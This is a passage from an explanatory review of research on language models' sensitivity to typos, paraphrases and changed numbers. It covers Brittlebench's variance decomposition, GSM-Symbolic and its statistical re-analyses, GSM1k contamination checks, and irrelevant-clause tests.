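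Paraphrases did little harm to most models' accuracy and raised the average accuracy of both Llama-3.1 models by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model-written paraphrase may be easier to read than the original because it standardises the language. Users' own paraphrases could be harder, so these small losses don't establish that the models are robust to them.

On HumanEval, the word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the altered text into their programs, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. This is a failure for anyone who wants working code, but it reflects copying more than a loss of programming ability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, padding cut Qwen-32B's score from 65% to 20%, while augmentation raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 54% to 66%.

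### Rankings, combined changes and chain of thought

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though many of the changes were small. When spaces were added around punctuation, the new rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the original, close to the 0.94 produced by swapping two adjacent models. The average was 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for newlines. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the rankings more stable, and the lowest correlation was then 0.74.

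Real messages can contain several kinds of noise at once, so the researchers also applied pairs of perturbations to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs cut accuracy by about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first. The researchers tested pairs only on this model, which was unusually sensitive to quotation marks even when they were the only change.

Chain of thought made Claude more accurate but only slightly more robust. Romanou and colleagues tested it with typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces:

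| Prompt | Original accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

These accuracies are far above Claude's 78.64% in the main test, partly because this analysis left out every question where the program failed to extract an answer. If perturbations also cause unreadable replies, the analysis understates how much they lower accuracy.

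The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only when the perturbation hasn't corrupted it too. GPT-5 graded the quality of each chain of thought, and its grades were lower under perturbation and higher for chains that ended in correct answers. But its instructions included the correct answer, so the higher grades may partly reflect whether the final answer matched rather than how good the reasoning was.

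### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench uses the law of total variance to separate question difficulty from sensitivity to the prompt. Record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let pᵢ be the share of versions in which the model gets question i right, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all questions. Then:

- total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)
- prompt part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- item part = average of pᵢ² − p̄²

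The prompt part measures how much results vary within each question, and the item part measures how much the questions differ from one another. The prompt part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ². The item part is the average of pᵢ² minus p̄². Their sum is p̄ − p̄², which equals the total, p̄(1 − p̄).

Suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each. It gets the first right in all four and the second right in two.

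| Question | Results | pᵢ | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The prompt part is 0.125, and the item part is (1 + 0.25)/2 − 0.75² = 0.0625. Brittlebench's brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, here 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds. To score a model across several benchmarks, the researchers divide the sum of the prompt parts by the sum of the totals.

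By this measure, perturbations account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than 25% in Claude and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, they account for more than half of the variance across models. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since few consistent differences between questions remain when models have nearly mastered a benchmark. The two invented benchmarks below have 100 questions each, and the model is equally unstable on both.

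| Benchmark | Always right | Always wrong | Right in half of versions | Total variance | Prompt part | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0.0196 | 0.01 | 51% |
| Harder | 66 | 30 | 4 | 0.2176 | 0.01 | 5% |

Only four answers change in each case. The share is ten times higher on the first benchmark because the total variance there is so small. A model can therefore have a high share and still perform very reliably.

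Saturation is a less convincing explanation for GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. A model that guesses among four options would also have nearly all of its variance in the prompt part, because its chance of being right is 25% on every question and in every version. Guessing would fit the low-confidence account of prompt sensitivity.

Because each prompt was run only once, the prompt part also includes random variation between runs, which a full decomposition would separate as a third part. The researchers therefore treat the prompt part as an upper bound.

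Repeated runs of other models suggest the excess could be large. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, scored the same unaltered questions twice on five open models and found that 7.5% of answers flipped, even though they had set the models to choose the most probable token every time. They attribute the flips to tiny numerical differences in how the hardware processes batches of prompts. A 7.5% flip rate corresponds to a variance of about 0.0375, half the rate. For a model that scores 80%, whose total variance is 0.16, this variance alone would produce a brittleness score of 23%.

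The score also depends on the choice of perturbations, since harsher changes produce more flips. Researchers can use it to compare models tested on the same perturbations, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

### How typos change tokens

One possible explanation for the word-level losses is that typos break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. The word "problem" may be a single token that appeared millions of times in the model's training data. "Porblem" has no token of its own, so the model might receive "por", "ble" and "m" and have to infer the word from those pieces.

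In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by comparing typos with filler phrases such as "um", which lengthen a prompt but leave its words intact. They altered 10% of the words. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original GSM8K problems, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with letters replaced by their keyboard neighbours and 56.9% with adjacent letters swapped. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost an average of 9.3 points to keyboard errors and 5.0 to swapped letters.

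A controlled test then held length constant. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 GSM8K problems in five conditions:

| Condition | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral words added | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

The model scored 2 points lower with keyboard errors than with neutral words of the same length, a gap that could be chance with 500 questions. It scored higher with swapped letters than with neutral words, although swapped letters fragmented the text as much as keyboard errors did. The losses are also puzzlingly small, since the same model lost 18 and 28 points at the same typo rate in the main GSM8K test. Better evidence comes from a regression over 4,160 examples, in which fragmentation was the strongest single predictor of a right answer becoming wrong.

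Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They applied 17 kinds of keyboard and speech noise and measured what share of the question's original tokens remained after each one. That share correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while adding new tokens lowered accuracy only slightly. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%. Models lost almost no accuracy when up to about 12% of words contained errors, so Brittlebench's rate of 50% is a severe test.

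The two studies differ on whether reasoning helps. Hu and colleagues found that allowing time to reason recovered almost all of the loss from typing errors. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 points without it. The way each study treated numbers may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues protected numbers from typos, while Zhu and colleagues report that damage to numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. A typo that turns 48 into 84 changes the problem, and reasoning cannot recover the original.

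Zhu and colleagues studied what fragmentation does inside a model by examining attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Fragments of misspelled words often received more attention than their share of the prompt would suggest. But suppressing that attention lowered accuracy, apparently because the models relied on the fragments to reconstruct the words. Restoring both the original tokens' representations and the original attention recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models. Restoring only the attention reduced accuracy further. The percentages are rough because each condition had 100 problems, but the interventions are more direct evidence of a cause than the correlations.

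*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that respond more strongly as typos increase and seem to correct them in larger models.

The repair works better in some models than in others of similar size and ability. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on the original requests but lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B. Typos were the most damaging kind of noise, while lowercase text did no measurable harm. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between model size and robustness to typos. It suggests that training data quality matters more, but it did not test this by varying the data.

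Tokenization cannot explain all of the Brittlebench results. Deleting stopwords leaves the other words whole, yet it lowered Claude's score by 4.6 points and GPT-5's by 8.3. Some of that drop may come from missing information, since words such as "of" and "to" can express a relation between quantities. Adding quotation marks at each end of the question changes none of its words, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score more than typos did.

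### Other tests of paraphrased benchmarks

Brittlebench found paraphrases almost harmless for every model except GPT-5. Other studies found larger effects, partly because they made or checked their paraphrases differently.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings on 15 to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, and one scored lower.

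There is little evidence that these paraphrases kept their meaning. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of distinct answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases, but that number can never fall as wordings are added, and it would also rise if the paraphrases had changed the question. The study also took each answer from the most probable first token, which can exaggerate sensitivity to wording.

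Model rankings barely changed in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and models with widely separated scores rarely change places. Several of Brittlebench's six open models had similar scores, so a small loss could reorder them more easily.

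*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of vocabulary and grammar separately. Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms in one version of each benchmark and changed the sentence structure in another, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. Across 23 models, synonyms cut MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and new sentence structures by 1.64. On SQuAD, where models extract answers from a passage, the F1 losses were much closer, at 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for new structures.

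The researchers conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar. But some of the synonyms damaged the questions. One question is about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more than others for survival. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". A psychology student who knew Maslow's theory might hesitate too, because the theory's established name was gone. In Brittlebench, where GPT-4o did the rewording, changing the vocabulary lowered Claude's score by only 0.08 points.

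Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Much of this could be because weak models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about the level of guessing, and lost 0.9 points. Models that started above 75% all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, whatever their size. On SQuAD, larger models tended to lose less.

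Contamination is another possible reason for losses under paraphrase. Navarro Carranza (2025) raised this possibility in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, after two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded ARC questions. The study did not test for contamination directly, and some of the paraphrases, when checked by hand, had added or omitted information. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but the correlation (−0.33 across six benchmarks) was not statistically significant.

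Hu and colleagues' results suggest that contamination explains at most part of the drop in scores. Rewriting questions as casual speech lowered their models' scores by 5.7 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on GSM1k, a newer set of problems made to match it. If memorised wording had caused most of the drop, scores on the newer problems should have fallen much less.

Paraphrasing can also change models' answers to opinion questions, which have no correct answer. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people had checked. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed their answers more often.

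Newer models have shown steadier averages in at least one setting. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues studied decisions such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword 285 prompts, and two model judges rejected 23 of the paraphrases. They then compared how often each of four models put the person or animal first under the original wording and under the remaining 262 paraphrases.

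| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable, but the interval for Jev is wide enough to include a large effect, and opposite changes on different prompts could cancel out. Individual choices often changed even without rewording. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each original prompt four times, each model made both choices on 35 to 38% of the prompts.

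## School maths problems with new names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

Typos and paraphrases don't change the answer to a question, so a model that has memorised the answer can still get it right. Changing the numbers in a maths problem changes the answer, so the memorised one no longer helps. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used such changes to argue that language models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

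GSM-Symbolic, by researchers mostly at Apple, is based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all solvable with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on the test problems, but these had been public since their release and could easily have entered the models' training data.

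### Turning a problem into a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 test problems at random and turned each into a template. They replaced names and numbers with variables, listed the values each variable could take and added conditions so that the problem still made sense. A template for the bakery problem could read: "{name} fills {t} trays with {r} {food} each and sells {s} {food}. How many {food} are left?"

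| Part of the template | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| name | Maria, Omar, Lin |
| food | rolls, buns, bagels |
| t | 3 to 9 |
| r | 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| s | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Condition | s is less than t × r |
| Answer | t × r − s |

The condition stops anyone from selling more than they baked, or exactly everything. It leaves 109 of the 140 combinations of numbers, and with three names and three foods the template can produce 981 problems. Some of them change only the names, some only the numbers and some both:

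| Version | Name | Food | t | r | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria | rolls | 4 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| New names | Lin | buns | 4 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| New numbers | Maria | rolls | 9 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Both | Omar | bagels | 6 | 12 | 50 | 22 |

Real templates often also need divisibility conditions. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about peeling and frying shrimps, in which the total must be divisible by both the number peeled per minute and the number fried at a time.

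Software checked that each template's conditions and answer agreed with the original problem, and the researchers read ten random variants of each template. They also reviewed any variant that fewer than two models solved. The finished benchmark has 50 variants of each of 100 problems, divided into 50 sets that each contain one variant of every problem.

### Results for the models of 2024

The study tested 25 models, 21 of them small or medium-sized open ones and four from OpenAI. Each prompt included eight solved examples and a request for a chain of thought. The table gives selected results, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets in brackets.

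| Model | Original 100 problems | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% (3.6) | 23.3% | 8.9% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% (2.9) | 53.8% | 28.3% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% (3.0) | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% (3.4) | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% (1.9) | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% (1.8) | 95.4% | 94.0% |

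Accuracy varied from set to set, even though every set required the same methods. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues also report that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants, often by more than one standard deviation.

Changing the numbers in the problems hurt performance more than changing the names. When only the names changed, the original score was near the middle of the distribution of new scores. Changing the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread, and changing both had a still larger effect. The researchers found even the spread from new names alarming, because they would not expect a different name to affect a pupil who understood the maths.

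Another test added or removed clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call:

| Version | Pricing rules | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | 60 × 0.60 | $36 |
| Standard | $0.50 after 10 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |
| One clause added | $0.30 after 25 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 | $24 |
| Two clauses added | 25% off bills over $10 | 24 × 0.75 | $18 |

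These clauses make the problem harder, so a lower score doesn't by itself show brittleness. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave more weight to the rate of decline, because accuracy seemed to fall faster than the number of steps rose. Their evidence for this is limited, since a clause can add more than one step. The effect varied greatly between models. Gemma2-9B-it lost almost half its accuracy with two extra clauses, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost none. Training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause slightly improved its accuracy on problems of that kind but reduced it on problems with two. The largest drops in the study, of up to 65%, came from GSM-NoOp, a version with irrelevant statements added.

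### Pattern matching and contamination

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, rather than repeating steps seen before. They hypothesise that a model instead matches a problem to similar ones in its training data and imitates their solutions. If so, changing a number could make the model match the problem to different examples and follow the wrong steps.

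The GSM-Symbolic paper also mentions contamination, a separate explanation that applies only to the original questions. Contamination would raise a model's score on the originals, but all 50 sets of variants would still be equally unfamiliar. It can therefore explain a gap between the originals and the variants, but not the differences in score among the sets of variants. Pattern matching could explain both, since it concerns how a model solves any problem, familiar or not.

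Accuracy drops more when the numbers change than when only the names change, but this does not establish that contamination is the cause. Contamination would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer stays right under new names and becomes wrong under new numbers. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder for a model that has never seen the test.

### How much spread chance predicts

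Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, asked how much the scores would vary by chance alone. If Gemma2-9B has a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4.1 points.

The best and worst of 50 scores lie much further apart than one standard error. For 50 random draws from a bell curve, the expected distance from lowest to highest is about 4.5 standard deviations. Chance would therefore give Gemma2-9B a range of about 4.5 × 4.1, or 18 points, which is wider than the range the Apple study reported. The same is true of the other models in this table:

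| Model | Standard error | Range expected from chance | Approximate observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 4.4 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma2-9B | 4.1 | 18 | 12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 10 | 7 |

The observed ranges are narrower because some problems are harder than others. Every set has a variant of each problem, so the mix of easy and hard problems stays the same. If v is the variance of the model's probabilities of success on the different problems, the standard error becomes

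√((p(1 − p) − v)/100),

where p is the average probability. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the problems and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. Its average is 80%, and v is 0.06. The standard error falls from 4 points to √((0.16 − 0.06)/100), or 3.2, and the expected range falls from 18 points to 14.

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the spread is unsurprising, but chance predicts its size only if we assume that the model is inconsistent across variants of the same problem. A model that, for each problem, solved either every variant or none would have no spread. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation of 3.0 implies that inconsistency within problems accounts for about 54% of the total variance, using the same split as Brittlebench.

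Mirzadeh and colleagues argue similarly in their reply that a true reasoner should get the same result on every renamed version of a problem as on the original. Gemma2-9B's results varied, although new names leave the arithmetic unchanged. Ivanova and colleagues answer that even a solver with a sound method sometimes adds incorrectly. The dispute is partly about whether such slips count as failures of reasoning, which the spread in results alone can't resolve.

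The spread rises with added clauses at least partly because scores vary more as accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. Ivanova and colleagues consider this sufficient, but some of the reported figures are too high for it to explain fully. For 100 independent problems, the standard deviation cannot exceed 5 points, but Phi-3.5-mini's was 6.3 with two clauses added. Estimation error or sets with fewer than 100 problems could account for some of the excess.

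### Whether accuracy fell at all

The original score also contains sampling error because it comes from only 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact when they compared it with the 50 variant scores, and found significant differences for most models. Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the model's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors.

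Ivanova and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test, which allows for error in both scores. Three models (Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) were significantly worse on the variants, Llama3-8B was significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The published version of *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges that its results are not significant under these assumptions.

The results for Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B probably come from a reporting error. In the Apple study's full results, each model has the same variant score and standard deviation as its instruction-trained version, despite a different score on the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran both models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, compared with 50.0% and 25.6% in the Apple study. Llama3-8B scored 55.0% and 47.4%,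 compared with 61.0% and 74.6%.

Testing each model separately can miss a small drop that many models share, so Ivanova and colleagues also compared scores across seven models. They used one from each family to avoid counting related models as independent evidence. The drop was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047), but not with the smallest (p = 0.078).

### The mixed-effects re-test

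Fisher's test ignores the fact that each variant belongs with a particular original. Długosz and colleagues used a generalised linear mixed model, which takes this into account, to re-test 20 of the open models. For each language model, it estimates how easy each of the 100 problems is and whether answering a variant instead of the original changes the odds of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = aₜ + b × variant.

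Here aₜ is the easiness of problem t, and "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for the original. The model is called mixed because it combines one effect shared by all problems, b, with easiness values that are assumed to be random draws from a bell curve. The shared effect is easiest to read as an odds ratio, eᵇ. An odds ratio of 0.5 would lower the language model's success rate on a problem from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 67% (2 to 1), or from 50% to 33%.

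To test for significance, the researchers refitted the statistical model to 2,000 resampled collections of problems, keeping each original together with its variants. Eight of the 20 language models had p-values below 0.05. After correction for 20 tests, only phi-2's result remained significant.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, with an average drop of 5.3 points across all 20, and tests with only 100 originals can easily miss a drop of that size. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so something about those problems could also explain a shared drop.

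### Larger numbers in the variants

Ivanova and colleagues found one such difference in a template about a child's toys. In the original problem there are 62 toys in total and the answer is 14, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it could never reproduce the original. They measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three operations in the toy problem right. With smaller, more realistic numbers, the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini rose from 82.1% to 86.6%, while Llama3-8B-instruct gained only 0.8 points. The estimates cover only one template, but Phi's 4.5-point gain is not far below its 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark.

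Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the size of the numbers and found no large change. They also extracted equations from Gemma2-9B-it's replies and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Errors accumulate over a solution, so if it needs four equations and any error makes the final answer wrong, the success rates become 95.7% and 93.4%. That would account for about 2 points of this model's 7.9-point drop.

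Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the two sets of problems with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, meaning that at some size, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. This gap is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

They then added a measure of arithmetic load to their statistical model, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. The bakery problem with 4, 12 and 30 has a load of 0.60 + 1.08 + 1.48 = 3.16, and the version with 9, 10 and 40 has a load of 3.56. The table shows the eight language models with a significant change and their results after this adjustment.

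| Model | Original | Variants | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
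| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

After controlling for arithmetic load, the effect was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Arithmetic load is a convincing explanation for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio moved much closer to 1, and a partial one for Mistral. The estimates for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it barely changed, so they may have lost significance mainly because the adjusted estimates are less precise. The measure of arithmetic load is also crude because it ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of operation required.

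### Different failure profiles

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts. One reworded the solved examples, and another divided each solution into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The remaining two asked for a Python program, which a computer then ran, so that the model no longer had to do the arithmetic. The results led the researchers to propose several kinds of failure:

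| Model | Prompts with a significant drop on variants | Proposed weakness |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | Original, reworded and structured | Arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | Original and reworded | Keeping track of which number belongs to which object |
| gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B | Original only | Reliance on learnt patterns |
| Llama-3-8B | Original only | Solving a problem while following an unfamiliar format |

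The evidence is strongest for phi-2, which dropped 17 points with the structured prompt but lost only 2 points or gained 4 with the programming prompts. It is weaker for gemma-2b, because the structured prompt lowered its score on the original problems from 19% to 12%, so it had little accuracy left to lose. For gemma-2-9b, rewording the examples only reduced the drop from 7.9 to 5.5 points, though a change that small can make a significant result insignificant. Llama-3-8B often left its answer empty with the two unfamiliar written formats, and its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% and 16%. This resembles the format failures that other researchers found when they paraphrased instructions.

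The researchers describe these profiles as hypotheses that need to be confirmed by examining the models' internals. Their re-test covers only open models of up to 27 billion parameters, none of them recent, and it did not repeat the tests with added or irrelevant clauses. It weakens the claim that all language models fail on new numbers, but it can't show how frontier models perform.

### Freshly written problems

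A test with entirely new problems can detect contamination without templates. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people were paid to write in imitation of GSM8K. The writers used no language models, and other annotators solved each problem independently to check its answer.

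The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, which reduces the problem of larger numbers that affects GSM-Symbolic. Given four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, human annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

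Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while frontier models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops (Spearman r² = 0.36), which suggests they had memorised some of the questions. The relationship leaves much of the variation unexplained.

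These models had learnt to do more than memorise. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems. Mistral's strongest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only that model from contamination, so they suggest that a capable enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the test.

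There is now evidence that Phi-2 has both contamination and weak arithmetic. Contamination inflates its score on the original problems, and weak arithmetic lowers its score on variants with larger numbers. Both could be true even if the model does some reasoning.

### Code, harder variants and newer models

If arithmetic slips caused the drop on variants, a model that wrote programs instead of calculating should lose less accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, with 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. The model worked through the problems with a written chain of thought, a single Python program, or a series of short programs whose results it could see before continuing.

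| Method | Original | Variants | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step programs | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Writing code did not reduce the drop, and the differences between the methods were not significant (p = 0.096). Haiku's remaining errors therefore seem to come more from setting up the problem than from calculation. For example, in one problem about corn and cannoli, the two programming methods each failed 9 of 11 variants, while written reasoning failed 2.

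Even a drop of 1 to 2 points may overstate the weakness. On another problem, all three methods repeatedly gave about 162 when the stored answer was 342. Kutakh attributes this to the model misunderstanding the problem, but an ambiguous question or a wrong stored answer would produce the same pattern.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also used the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and found that stronger models largely withstood changes in format and wording. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the Apple tests in March 2026 with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the 2024 findings no longer describe frontier models.

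Random sampling can make a model look more robust than it is, because it may miss the variants that are hardest for the model. Mondorf and colleagues searched for those variants with a program that changes one slot of the template at a time and keeps the versions with the highest estimated difficulty. The estimate is the distance between the model's internal representation of its reply and its representations of correct replies to the same template. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong reply had the larger distance in 80% of comparisons with a correct one.

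In Llama, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models, the search produced drops up to five times larger than random sampling did. Replies at moderate distances mostly contained small arithmetic errors, while those at large distances were often completely wrong. The model's certainty was a poor guide to whether its reply was correct, since wrong replies had lower certainty than correct ones in only 56% of comparisons. Low confidence therefore explains little about these failures, though it may explain why a model switches between multiple-choice options.

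### The same problems in fifteen languages

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) translated the 100 English templates into 14 other languages, including Danish, Hindi, Japanese and Marathi. Native speakers checked the translations and adapted currencies and units. The benchmark has 20 problems per template in each language, or 30,000 in total, with matching solutions across languages.

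The researchers also repaired the English templates. They read every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong and clarified the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about how much more likely one outcome of a dice roll was than another could be answered with either a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Automated tests now confirm that each template can reproduce its original problem, which fixes the fault that Ivanova and colleagues found.

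A mixed-effects model of the results for open models showed that larger models did better, as did models with reasoning switched on. Models also did better in languages with more text on the web and somewhat worse in languages whose grammar differs more from English. By these estimates, a 32-billion-parameter model performs as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English.

Increasing model size and using reasoning narrowed the gap between languages with little text on the web and those with a lot, but did little for languages with very different grammar. Differences between languages appeared mainly in the later steps of a solution, so reading the question was not the main difficulty. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-7B still has a gap between the original problems and the template variants in English, Danish and Marathi after the repairs.

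## Irrelevant sentences added to a problem

The last test in the Apple study, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that the solver should ignore. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are slightly smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

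Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements of this kind to the GSM-Symbolic templates and gave the models the same eight solved examples as before.

| Model | Without the statement | With the statement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 79.1% | 22.3% | 56.8 |
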